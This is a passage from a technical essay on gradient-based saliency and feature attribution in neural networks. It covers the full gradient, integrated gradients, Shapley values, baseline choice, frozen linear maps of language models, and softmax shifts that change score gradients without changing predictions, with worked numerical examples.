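Small regions also limit what people can calculate from the local weights. Villani and McBurney show that these weights directly give exact SHAP values, provided that replacing any combination of features with reference values keeps the input in the same region. This would rarely be true in a network like the one trained on MNIST.

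Comparing the regions of different inputs can be useful even when no two inputs share one. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, use this comparison to check whether a prediction about a person depends on biased training labels. They change the labels of a few training examples, retrain the network and see whether its prediction for that person changes. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they first rank the examples by two measures. One is the share of hidden units that are in the same state for the example and for the person, because they expect inputs with similar patterns to have similar local weights. The other is a linear regression estimate of how much each label affects the prediction.

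On the German credit dataset, a search of every permitted label showed that changing a single label could alter the prediction for 38 of 182 people. The ranking found such a label within a limited number of attempts in all 38 cases, compared with 17 for random choice and 15 for ranking by ordinary distance between inputs. This use needs only similarity between linear models, so it can work even when the regions are very small.

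### The constant that the gradient leaves out

Even within one region, the gradient is only part of the exact model because it omits the constant term. If the final bias in the two-unit network were 10.5 instead of 0.5, the output at (3, 1) would be 15.5, but the gradient would still be (1, 4).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proposed a way to account for the constant. Their starting point is a ReLU network without biases. Doubling its input doubles every sum and switches no unit, so the output doubles too. For such a network, gradient times input adds up exactly to the output. A bias behaves like the weight of an additional input that is always 1, so the same rule extends to networks with biases:

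f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

In the two-unit network at (3, 1), the features contribute 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. The biases are −1, 0 and 0.5, and the output's derivatives with respect to them are 2, −1 and 1, so they contribute −2, 0 and 0.5. The total is 5.5, which equals the network's output. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient and the bias terms together the full gradient.

They also prove that no method that produces only a saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for piecewise linear functions in general. A map depends only weakly on the input if it stays the same throughout a linear region, as the gradient does. It is complete if some fixed formula can recover the output from the map and the input. In a second version of completeness, the formula recovers the difference from a baseline output, using the maps and inputs for both points. Both versions are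 looser than the usual requirement that contributions add up.

The proof is a counting argument. With D features, the function in a region has D weights and one constant, but a map has only D entries. Some functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover every function's outputs from its map. This assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise one entry could encode two numbers, for example by alternating their digits. Networks without biases are an exception, because all their local constants are zero.

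Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) both lie where the gradient is (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns (2.5, 3.5) to the first input and (10, 6) to the second, so the more important feature changes even though both inputs share the same linear model. They find this counterintuitive, and the attributions are wrong as a description of the local model. But they make sense as an account of how the output built up from the baseline, because part of each path runs through the region where x₂ has the larger weight.

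The constant can be a large part of the output. In *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress and then reproduce images of a white square rotated by random angles. When the network had biases, the constant part produced most of the square, and the part that multiplied the input only corrected its edges. The constant could do this because it is fixed only within a region. Rotating the square changes which units are active, and each pattern of active units has its own constant. The input can therefore affect the output through the choice of region, and the gradient does not show this effect. But the network reproduced images rather than classifying them, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a typical classifier.

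The full gradient is exact, but it has one term for every feature and every bias, too many to show in one picture. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute values of the terms, rescale them and add them up across layers into one heatmap. They acknowledge that this heatmap is approximate and, like every saliency map, cannot have both properties.

### Splitting the linear model into paths

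Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, accept that the gradient is the exact weight vector but object that it mixes reasons for and against a class. To address this, they divide the network into paths, which are connected sets of hidden units.

The two-unit network has one path through each unit. At (3, 1), the path through h₁ has weights (2, 2) and raises the output by 6. The path through h₂ has weights (−1, 2) and lowers it by 1. The gradient is the sum of the two weight vectors, (1, 4), which doesn't show that one path raises the output and the other lowers it. Lim and colleagues would explain the prediction using only the units that favour the class in question.

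In an image network, some paths correspond to recognisable parts. In one photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. When the network mistook a mantis for a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. The researchers also added pixels to an image in order of their rank and measured the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Their maps scored 0.936, integrated gradients 0.926 and the plain gradient 0.822. Gradient times input, which scored 0.883, is a fairer comparison than the plain gradient because their maps also multiply the path's weights by the pixel values.

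Keeping only some paths makes the explanation more consistent but less accurate as a model of the network. With only the path through h₁, raising x₁ by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.2. The output actually rises by 0.1, as the full gradient predicts, because the omitted unit also responds.

### Smooth activations and attention

Many newer networks, including most large language models, do not use plain ReLU units. One common replacement is Swish, which multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The sigmoid acts as a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1. Its value changes whenever x changes, so the unit is not exactly linear in any region.

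At x = 1 the gate is 0.731, so the output is also 0.731. The derivative is 0.928, because raising x also opens the gate further. Freezing the gate at 0.731 makes the unit a linear function with slope 0.731. This function matches the output at x = 1 but predicts changes badly. Raising x to 1.1 increases the true output by 0.094, while the derivative predicts 0.093 and the frozen slope predicts 0.073.

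The derivative can also reproduce the output if a constant is added: 0.928 × 1 − 0.197 = 0.731. Srinivas and Fleuret treat this −0.197 as an implicit bias, which extends the full gradient to smooth units. A ReLU unit's gate stays at 0 or 1 throughout a region, so the frozen slope and the derivative are equal. With a smooth unit, people have to choose between a slope that reproduces the output without a constant and one that describes how the output changes.

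Attention causes a similar problem. It takes a weighted average of values computed from the tokens, and the weights are also computed from the tokens, so the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Villani and McBurney show that even with ReLU units, multiplying the outputs of two layers produces higher-order terms instead of a linear model.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the freezing method to complete language models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. He fixed the gates in the activations, the attention weights, and the factors by which normalisation layers rescale their inputs at the values they take for a given text. The remaining computation is linear and gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results should reproduce the vector from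 which the model predicts the next token.

It reproduced the vector with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, did not reproduce it. Golden then found the directions in which each matrix had the strongest effect and translated them into tokens. A few directions accounted for nearly all of each matrix's effect. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and the leading directions included "most" and "one".

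This exactness differs from that of a ReLU network. Golden states that the frozen map holds only at the input for which he computed it and fails at nearby inputs, so it cannot predict what a change of wording would do. Reproducing one output is also a weak test, because many matrices turn a given input into a given output. When the input and output are single numbers, dividing the output by the input gives a slope that works, whatever the function.

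The result also depends on which terms one freezes. In Llama, the activation multiplies a Swish term by a second linear term, and Golden freezes the Swish term. Freezing the second term and the sigmoid inside the Swish instead would also make the layer linear and reproduce the same output, but with different weights. Using a particular frozen map therefore requires a reason to treat those parts of the computation as fixed. This is a substantial assumption for attention, because a word may affect the prediction mainly by directing attention to another word. The frozen map omits that effect, whereas the ordinary gradient includes it for small changes.

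## The view that the gradient measures sensitivity and not contribution

Despite the limits described so far, the gradient still measures the effect of small changes correctly. Montavon and colleagues accept this but deny that the gradient explains a prediction. They define an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision in a given example. Baehrens and colleagues had asked instead how an input would have to change to receive a different label, so part of the dispute is about what "explanation" should mean. Whatever the word means, there is also the mathematical question of whether we can work out from the derivatives at an input how much each feature contributed to the output there.

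### What the derivatives add up to

Montavon and colleagues score each feature by the square of its derivative. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient:

(∂f/∂x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² + … = ‖∇f‖².

In the network with two ReLU units, the gradient at the input (3, 1) is (1, 4). The scores are the squared components, 1 and 16, which add up to 17, while the output is 5.5. If the input moves by 0.01 times the gradient, to (3.01, 1.04), the output rises by 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.17, and x₂ accounts for 0.16 of that. The squares therefore divide a possible rise in the output among the features, and calculating them doesn't involve the output's value of 5.5.

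Their distinction between what makes an image more or less a car and what makes it a car is based on this calculation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already made the same distinction for partial derivatives in general.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates this view with a network that correctly classifies a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The sensitivity heatmap highlights the flowers. Changing those pixels to show more of the bird would probably raise the score, but flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The example shows how a pixel could have a large derivative without being evidence. It is less convincing as a claim about this particular network, which might have learned from its training photographs to associate flowers with roosters. Baehrens and colleagues could also accept the heatmap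 as an explanation, since they explained some handwritten 2s by their missing strokes.

As an alternative, Montavon and colleagues start from a root point, an input at which the output is zero. They take the derivatives there and multiply each one by the difference between the feature's actual value and its value at the root point. The products add up to the output, apart from an error due to the function's curvature. In a ReLU network without biases, the error disappears if the root point is on the line from the zero input to the actual input and very close to zero, and the method then gives gradient times input.

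### From one derivative to an average of many

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it concerns tiny changes around the input. They call a method global if it measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline, although it still explains only a single prediction. A formula connects the two. Removing feature i by setting it to zero lowers the output by

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ as xᵢ goes from 0 to its present value).

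In the two-unit network, with x₂ held at 1, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 when x₁ is between 0 and 2, and 1 when it is between 2 and 3. The average from 0 to 3 is 5/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 5, the full drop in output when x₁ is removed from the input (3, 1). The gradient at (3, 1) contains only the last of these derivatives, 1. The effect of removing a feature depends on the sensitivities at many inputs, most of them some distance from the one being explained.

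Ancona and colleagues write that local and global attribution converge only if the model is linear. Even in a linear model, the two can rank the features in different orders, as the example of the two investments shows.

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) sorts the methods into three groups. Gradients show how a small change in the input affects the score. Signal methods are used to find the input patterns that activate a network's inner units. Attribution methods divide the output among the features, and the paper distinguishes them from gradients by completeness, the requirement that the features' shares add up to the output. Under this classification, a plain gradient isn't expected to meet that requirement, so it is not a defect that it doesn't.

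### A function that is flat at the input

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature and one ReLU unit to show how far sensitivity and contribution can diverge:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though the output has risen from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the rise. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that if an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. They call the axiom Sensitivity(a). The name is confusing here because the axiom is a requirement on contributions, and the gradient violates it by measuring sensitivity.

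Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies it. For an input x and a baseline b, feature i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the way from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1.

Functions can flatten in this way when a network has more evidence than it needs. Suppose that f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where each feature is 1 if a certain wheel of a car is visible and 0 otherwise. With both wheels visible, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Removing either wheel alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. A test that removes one feature at a time therefore gives each wheel a score of zero, as the gradient does, even though the test uses no derivatives. Removing both wheels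 lowers the output to 0, and integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each wheel.

The flat function shows that the gradient doesn't measure contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The zero gradient is still correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change from x = 2 in either direction has no effect. The axiom also requires a baseline, which the gradient doesn't have. If the baseline were 1.5, the output would be 1 at both points and the contribution would also be zero.

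### A product of two features

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, consider f = x₁x₂ at the input (5, 1000). The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the gradient is (1000, 5). This ranks x₁ above x₂, which is correct for small changes of equal size, since raising x₁ by 0.01 adds 10 to the output and raising x₂ by 0.01 adds only 0.05. They object that x₂ contributes more to the output of 5,000.

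The function alone doesn't support that claim. With a baseline of zero, removing either factor costs the whole 5,000, and integrated gradients assigns 2,500 to each. Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, also produce a tie. To calculate them, one starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each feature's turn. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With d features, this is

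φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. Here v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. In the product, whichever factor comes first adds nothing and the other adds 5,000, so each averages 2,500.

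With other baselines, the two attributions are no longer equal, and either input can receive the larger one. With a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients assigns 1,503 to x₁ and 3,493 to x₂. With a baseline of (1, 900), it assigns 3,800 to x₁ and 300 to x₂.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose a causal measure that replaces the single baseline with an average. They fix a feature at its value, average the output over the other features, and subtract the average of that result over the feature's whole range. Suppose both factors vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1,000. Then x₁ = 5 scores (5 − 500) × 500 = −247,500, and x₂ = 1,000 scores (1,000 − 500) × 500 = 250,000. On this measure x₂ raises the output and x₁ lowers it, because 5 is a low value for this range and 1,000 is the highest. This may be the intuition behind their objection, but the scores depend on the assumed range.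 They also don't satisfy completeness, a property Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider irrelevant to causal strength.

They also criticise integrated gradients. For a product *ab* with the baseline (2, 2), the method assigns about 3.5 to *a* at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). They find it misleading that *a* receives different amounts when neither its value nor its baseline has changed. But raising *a* from 2 to 3 has a larger effect when *b* is larger, so there is good reason for a method that compares outputs to assign more to *a*.

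### One prediction, several answers

The two-unit network allows all these measures to be compared on the same prediction. With (0, 0) as the baseline, removal and Shapley values can be calculated from only four of the network's outputs.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 5.5 |

Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 5, from 5.5 to 0.5. Setting x₂ to zero instead lowers it by 4, to 1.5. The two drops add up to 9, although the output rises by only 5 between the baseline and the input.

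For integrated gradients, the path runs through the points (3α, α). The sum inside the first unit is 4α − 1, so this unit becomes active a quarter of the way along. The sum inside the second unit is 3α − 2α = α, so that unit is active along the whole path. The gradient is therefore (−1, 2) for the first quarter of the path and (1, 4) for the rest. For x₁, the average is ¼ × (−1) + ¾ × 1 = 0.5, and multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 3, gives 1.5. For x₂, the average is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 4 = 3.5, and multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 1, gives 3.5.

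The Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output by 1 and x₂ then raises it by 4. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing and x₁ then adds 5. The Shapley values are therefore 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | 7 |
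| Removal, one at a time | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |

(That the gradient also adds up to 5 is a coincidence. At (4, 1) it is still (1, 4), but the output there is 6 above the baseline.)

The gradient ranks x₂ well above x₁, but removal ranks x₁ first. This supports Montavon and colleagues' view, because someone who took the larger derivative for the larger contribution would pick the wrong feature by the removal measure. However, integrated gradients and Shapley values also rank the two features differently, even though both methods are complete and use the same baseline. They differ because integrated gradients changes both features together along a path that doesn't pass through (3, 0) or (0, 1), whereas the Shapley calculation uses those points and none between them.

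No pair of numbers could match all the removals. The numbers for x₁ and x₂ would have to be 5 and 4, but they would also have to add up to 5, the drop in output when both are removed. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for five methods, including integrated gradients, gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal. None of the five can match the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly.

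Each of the two complete methods has a proof that it is unique. Sarpong and Commey list the conditions that together only Shapley values meet: completeness, linearity, equal shares for interchangeable features, and nothing for a feature that never changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features equally. The two proofs are compatible because Shapley's uses outputs with each feature at either its baseline or its actual value, while the other uses gradients along a path.

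Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that neither proof settles which method to use. Their example is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. x₁ is always the smaller on the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley calculation gives each feature 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at zero. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

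### Baselines, encodings and units

Defenders of the gradient can therefore reply that measuring a contribution, unlike measuring sensitivity, requires choosing a baseline and a rule for dividing joint effects among features.

Kindermans and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter even when the predictions don't change. They add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it, so every output and gradient stays the same. In the two-unit network, subtracting 1 from both features turns the input (3, 1) into (2, 0). With the biases adjusted, the gradient is still (1, 4), but gradient times input changes from (3, 4) to (2, 0). Integrated gradients from a zero baseline changes from (1.5, 3.5) to (3, 0), because zero now corresponds to the old point (1, 1).

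They tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient heatmaps were identical, but their heatmaps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with a zero baseline differed. With a black image as the baseline, the integrated gradients heatmaps matched, because black shifts along with the data. They differed again when a chequered pattern was added to every image instead of a uniform shift.

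Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods are unreliable if they respond to a change that has no effect on the model. Another reading is that the baseline helps define what the attribution measures, so it has to be translated into the new encoding along with the data. Moving the shifted network's baseline from zero to (−1, −1) makes integrated gradients give (1.5, 3.5) again.

Sensitivity also depends on a convention, the units of measurement. If x₁ were recorded in units ten times as large, its value would be 0.3 instead of 3 and its derivative would be 10 instead of 1, well above the 4 for x₂. The contributions in the table would stay the same, because the larger derivative multiplies a smaller value. Pixels share a natural scale, so this seldom matters for photographs. But when the inputs are age and income, ranking them by gradient means little until someone decides what change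 in age is comparable to a given change in income.

### What contributions reveal about small changes

The examples so far show that a gradient can't stand in for a contribution. People also often do the reverse, using contributions such as Shapley values to answer questions about what would happen if something changed. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

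Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives the same attribution it would receive from its own function alone.

With one feature, completeness requires the contribution to be f(x) − f(b). If x = 2 and b = 0 again, the flat function and x/2 both rise from 0 to 1, but their slopes at the input are 0 and 1/2. A third function could rise to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and then fall to 1 at x = 2, where its slope would be −1. The contribution is 1 in all three cases, so one can't infer from it whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. By linearity, the example extends to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's contribution.

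Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test in which a user sees only the attribution and has to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falls" with probability p is right with probability 1 − p about a rising model and p about a falling one, and these add up to 1. No rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. The proof requires that the baseline, or some of the data serving as one, lies outside the range of changes in question. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and that range, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Linear models are not flexible enough, and for them the attributions do identify the behaviour.

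*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this is unsurprising because a linear account obviously can't capture a highly nonlinear model. It gives its own impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features, and recommends attributing the output to groups. The criticism is fair for large changes, but it doesn't explain why integrated gradients and SHAP fail for arbitrarily small ones, where the gradient succeeds even though it also gives just one number per feature.

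The theorem weakens one argument for preferring contributions, which is that a method that accounts for the whole output must be more reliable. Such a method may explain how the output differs from the baseline better than the gradient does, yet be worse at predicting the effect of a small change. For larger changes, where the gradient can also fail, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

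### Contribution as a choice of weights

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, ask how much freedom the usual axioms leave. They consider methods that are complete relative to a fixed baseline b, linear in the model, and give nothing to a feature the model ignores. For a smooth model, every such method assigns the features

∇f(x) × (x − b) + remainder,

with the multiplication done feature by feature. If the method also responds in a controlled way to changes in the model, the remainder is at most L × d × M/2. Here L measures how strongly the method responds, d is the number of features and M is the greatest curvature of the model. In a nearly linear model, all these methods are therefore close to gradient times input, and sensitivity and contribution are again related as in the investment example.

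The bound is much less informative for an image network, where d can exceed 150,000. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, so M does not keep the bound small there. In the two-unit network, gradient times input gives (3, 4) and integrated gradients gives (1.5, 3.5), but the Shapley values are (3, 2), which reverse the ranking.

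They consider completeness too restrictive and build a framework without it. It keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition, that models with nearly equal outputs everywhere must receive nearly equal attributions. Any method that meets both conditions has the form

φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y).

The measure μ assigns a positive or negative weight to each part of the input space, and the attribution is the weighted sum of the model's outputs. Choosing an attribution method therefore means choosing a measure for each feature and input. For one-at-a-time removal, the measure puts a weight of 1 on the actual input and −1 on the input without the feature. The Shapley value of x₁ in the two-unit network puts ½ on (3, 1) and (3, 0) and −½ on (0, 1) and (0, 0), which gives ½ × (5.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 3.

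Other measures average over data instead of using a single baseline. One of them, partial dependence, has long been used in statistics. It holds a feature at its value and averages the output over all values of the other features. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure is the true contribution, so the choice must depend on the question a person wants to answer.

The plain gradient does not fit this form because it violates the continuity condition. Adding very fine ripples to a model can change its derivative at a point by any amount while leaving its outputs almost unchanged everywhere. Integrated gradients also violates the condition when there are two or more features, because ripples that run alongside the path can alter the derivatives on it. The framework therefore separates methods that compare outputs from methods that use derivatives, which is a different division from the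 one between contribution and sensitivity.

### The gradient in recent surveys

Surveys published in 2026 describe the gradient as a measure of sensitivity but still classify it as an attribution method. Sarpong and Commey include saliency maps in a taxonomy of additive attribution, the task of dividing a prediction among features. They note that the plain gradient assigns zero to features the model ignores and is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, but that it fails completeness and Sensitivity(a). (Elsewhere the survey lists saliency as satisfying Sensitivity(a), which the flat function disproves.) They mainly argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline, path or other choices behind each heatmap. They also write that every additive method needs an explicit or implicit reference point, and the plain gradient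 has none.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, places saliency maps under "input attribution" alongside SHAP. It defines this category as methods for finding the features that most influence an output, and describes saliency maps as estimates of how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. "Influence" can mean either sensitivity or contribution. A developer who uses one of these methods to debug a model still has to find out whether its numbers describe a small change from the present input or a difference from some baseline.

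## The view that a class score's gradient need not describe the classifier

Most of the work described so far differentiates a single class score, but a classifier's prediction depends on how all its scores compare. A year after proposing the full gradient, Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that one can therefore change the gradients of the class scores arbitrarily without changing any prediction, so they call individual scores and their gradients "meaningless on their own".

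The argument concerns networks that end in a softmax. It affects the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues and the many later methods that start from a class score. It doesn't affect models that forecast a quantity or the definition of Baehrens and colleagues, who differentiated a probability.

### A shift that the softmax cancels

Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every class score. One line shows that the probabilities stay the same, and a second shows what happens to the gradients:

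exp(Sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)) = Pᵢ

∇(Sᵢ + g) = ∇Sᵢ + ∇g.

The function g has to be the same for every class, but it can depend on the input in any way, so ∇g can be any vector.

Suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, with scores S₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and S₂ = x₁ − x₂. The third feature appears in neither score. At the input (1, 0.5, 0.2), the scores are 2.5 and 0.5, and the first class has a probability of 0.88. The table shows the effect of two shifts.

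| Added to both scores | Scores | Probability of class 1 | Gradient of S₁ | Gradient of S₁ − S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 10x₃ | 4.5, 2.5 | 0.88 | (2, 1, 10) | (1, 2, 0) |
| −2x₁ − x₂ | 0, −2 | 0.88 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |

In the second row, x₃ would be by far the brightest spot on a saliency map, although changing x₃ cannot alter any prediction. In the third row, the shift is −S₁, so the map for class 1 is blank at every input. Statisticians often choose this version when they fit a logistic regression with several classes. They fix one class's score at zero because the data determine only the differences between scores.

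Even the first row, which is unmodified, is a poor guide to the classifier. The gradient of S₁ ranks x₁ above x₂. But x₁ raises both scores, so increasing it by 0.1 widens the gap between them by only 0.1, while the same increase in x₂ widens it by 0.2.

### Scores as a model of the data

If score gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that the saliency maps of ordinary networks so often show the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation that treats the scores as a description of the data. They define the joint density of an input x and a class i as

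p(x, i) = exp(Sᵢ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing p(x, i) by its sum over all classes gives the probability of class i for the input x, and the result is exactly the softmax. If all classes are equally common, then

log p(x | i) = Sᵢ(x) + constant, and therefore ∇ log p(x | i) = ∇Sᵢ(x).

On this reading, the gradient of the "cat" score shows how to make the image a more typical cat picture, according to a density model that was not trained deliberately. Adding the shift g changes the density this model assigns to each input, but not the odds between the classes at that input. Ordinary training only rewards correct odds, so it does not directly constrain g.

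On this reading, an older technique from Simonyan and colleagues, which searches for an image with the highest possible score for a class, is looking for a peak of this density. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that such images may be of limited use for understanding how the network tells classes apart.

They hypothesize that a density defined this way resembles real photographs to some extent in ordinary networks, although the definition doesn't ensure it. They also hypothesize that gradients become more structured and more explanatory as the resemblance improves.

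### Four versions of a ResNet-18

To test this, they trained four versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary baseline, and the second added score matching, which trains a model so that the gradient of its log-density matches that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but an identity replaces it with two quantities that depend only on the model: the curvature of the log-density and the squared length of its gradient. They estimated the curvature by adding slight noise to a photograph and measuring how much the score changed. A network does well on this objective if its score peaks at real photographs and falls when noise is added.

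The third version, anti-score-matching, pushed the curvature in the opposite direction up to a limit. The fourth only penalised long gradients. To judge each density model, the researchers started from random images, changed them step by step along the gradient of a class score, and had a separately trained classifier identify the resulting images.

| Version | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
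|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

To the researchers' surprise, the gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images, although it involves no density modelling. Because the penalty is also one of the two parts of score matching, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better density model from that of a smoother network. The results also depended on tuning. Among the score-matched networks with an accuracy above 70%, the share of recognised images ranged from 41% to 86%.

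Another result fits the hypothesis less well, since the baseline gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Its density model is therefore poor in at least this respect, and so a less convincing explanation for the structure in ordinary saliency maps. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would align the density with the data at all.

To test how well each network's gradients explained the baseline's predictions, they replaced the pixels those gradients ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how accurately the baseline still classified the images. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks identified the pixels the baseline could do without better than its own gradients did. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes.

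If a gradient described the particular classifier it came from, it would be odd for another network's gradient to describe that classifier better. A defender of the sensitivity view can reply that the baseline's gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while the test makes large ones. The gradient of a smoother network trained on the same photographs could well predict the effect of large changes better.

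Later work narrowed the density explanation. Unlike a classifier, a density model has to describe the whole image, including the background. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) consider an ideal classifier, whose probabilities are computed from the true distribution of each class. They prove that the gradients of these probabilities are zero for every part of the image that is statistically independent of the class.

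Suppose cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds. A more common background then makes a picture more likely by the same factor, whether it shows a cat or a dog. It therefore adds the same amount to both scores, just as g does, and cancels out of the probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that gradients look meaningful when they follow the class-relevant part of the data rather than the whole data distribution, and use this to explain why robust models have clearer gradients.

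### Removal tests that use the score

The density reading leads to an objection to a common way of checking heatmaps. If a score is a log-density plus a constant, then the change in the score when someone replaces pixels is

Sᵢ(altered x) − Sᵢ(x) = log [p(altered x | i) / p(x | i)].

A removal test that records this change measures how much more or less typical of the class the altered image is than the original, according to the implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

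In the two-class example, after the shift by 10x₃, setting x₃ to zero lowers the first score from 4.5 to 2.5, and setting x₁ to zero also lowers it by 2. By the score, the two features are equally important, so the test would support a heatmap that highlights x₃. But removing x₃ leaves the probability at 0.88, while removing x₁ lowers it to 0.73. This objection needs only the shift, so it holds even if one doesn't accept the density reading.

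### An altered VGG19

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out such a shift in VGG19, a full-sized image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They added up the activations at the top left corner of its last pooling layer and multiplied the sum by 10. Adding the result to every class score left all the probabilities unchanged.

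They then made Grad-CAM heatmaps from an inner layer of each network. For a photograph containing a football, the heatmap from the original network's score highlighted the ball. The heatmap from the altered network's score highlighted the top left corner, and did so again for the class "maze". Heatmaps from the probabilities were the same for both networks.

Further training would not undo the change to the network, because the training error depends on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to the added quantity is zero. If the altered network were trained from the beginning with the same starting weights, it would end up with the same weights as the original. Lerma and Lucas note that someone with access to a shared model could make this change to undermine trust in it, and that the change would be hard to detect from the model's outputs.

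### Outputs that the shift can't affect

The simplest reply is to differentiate something else. In the difference between two scores, g cancels:

∇(Sᵢ + g) − ∇(Sⱼ + g) = ∇Sᵢ − ∇Sⱼ.

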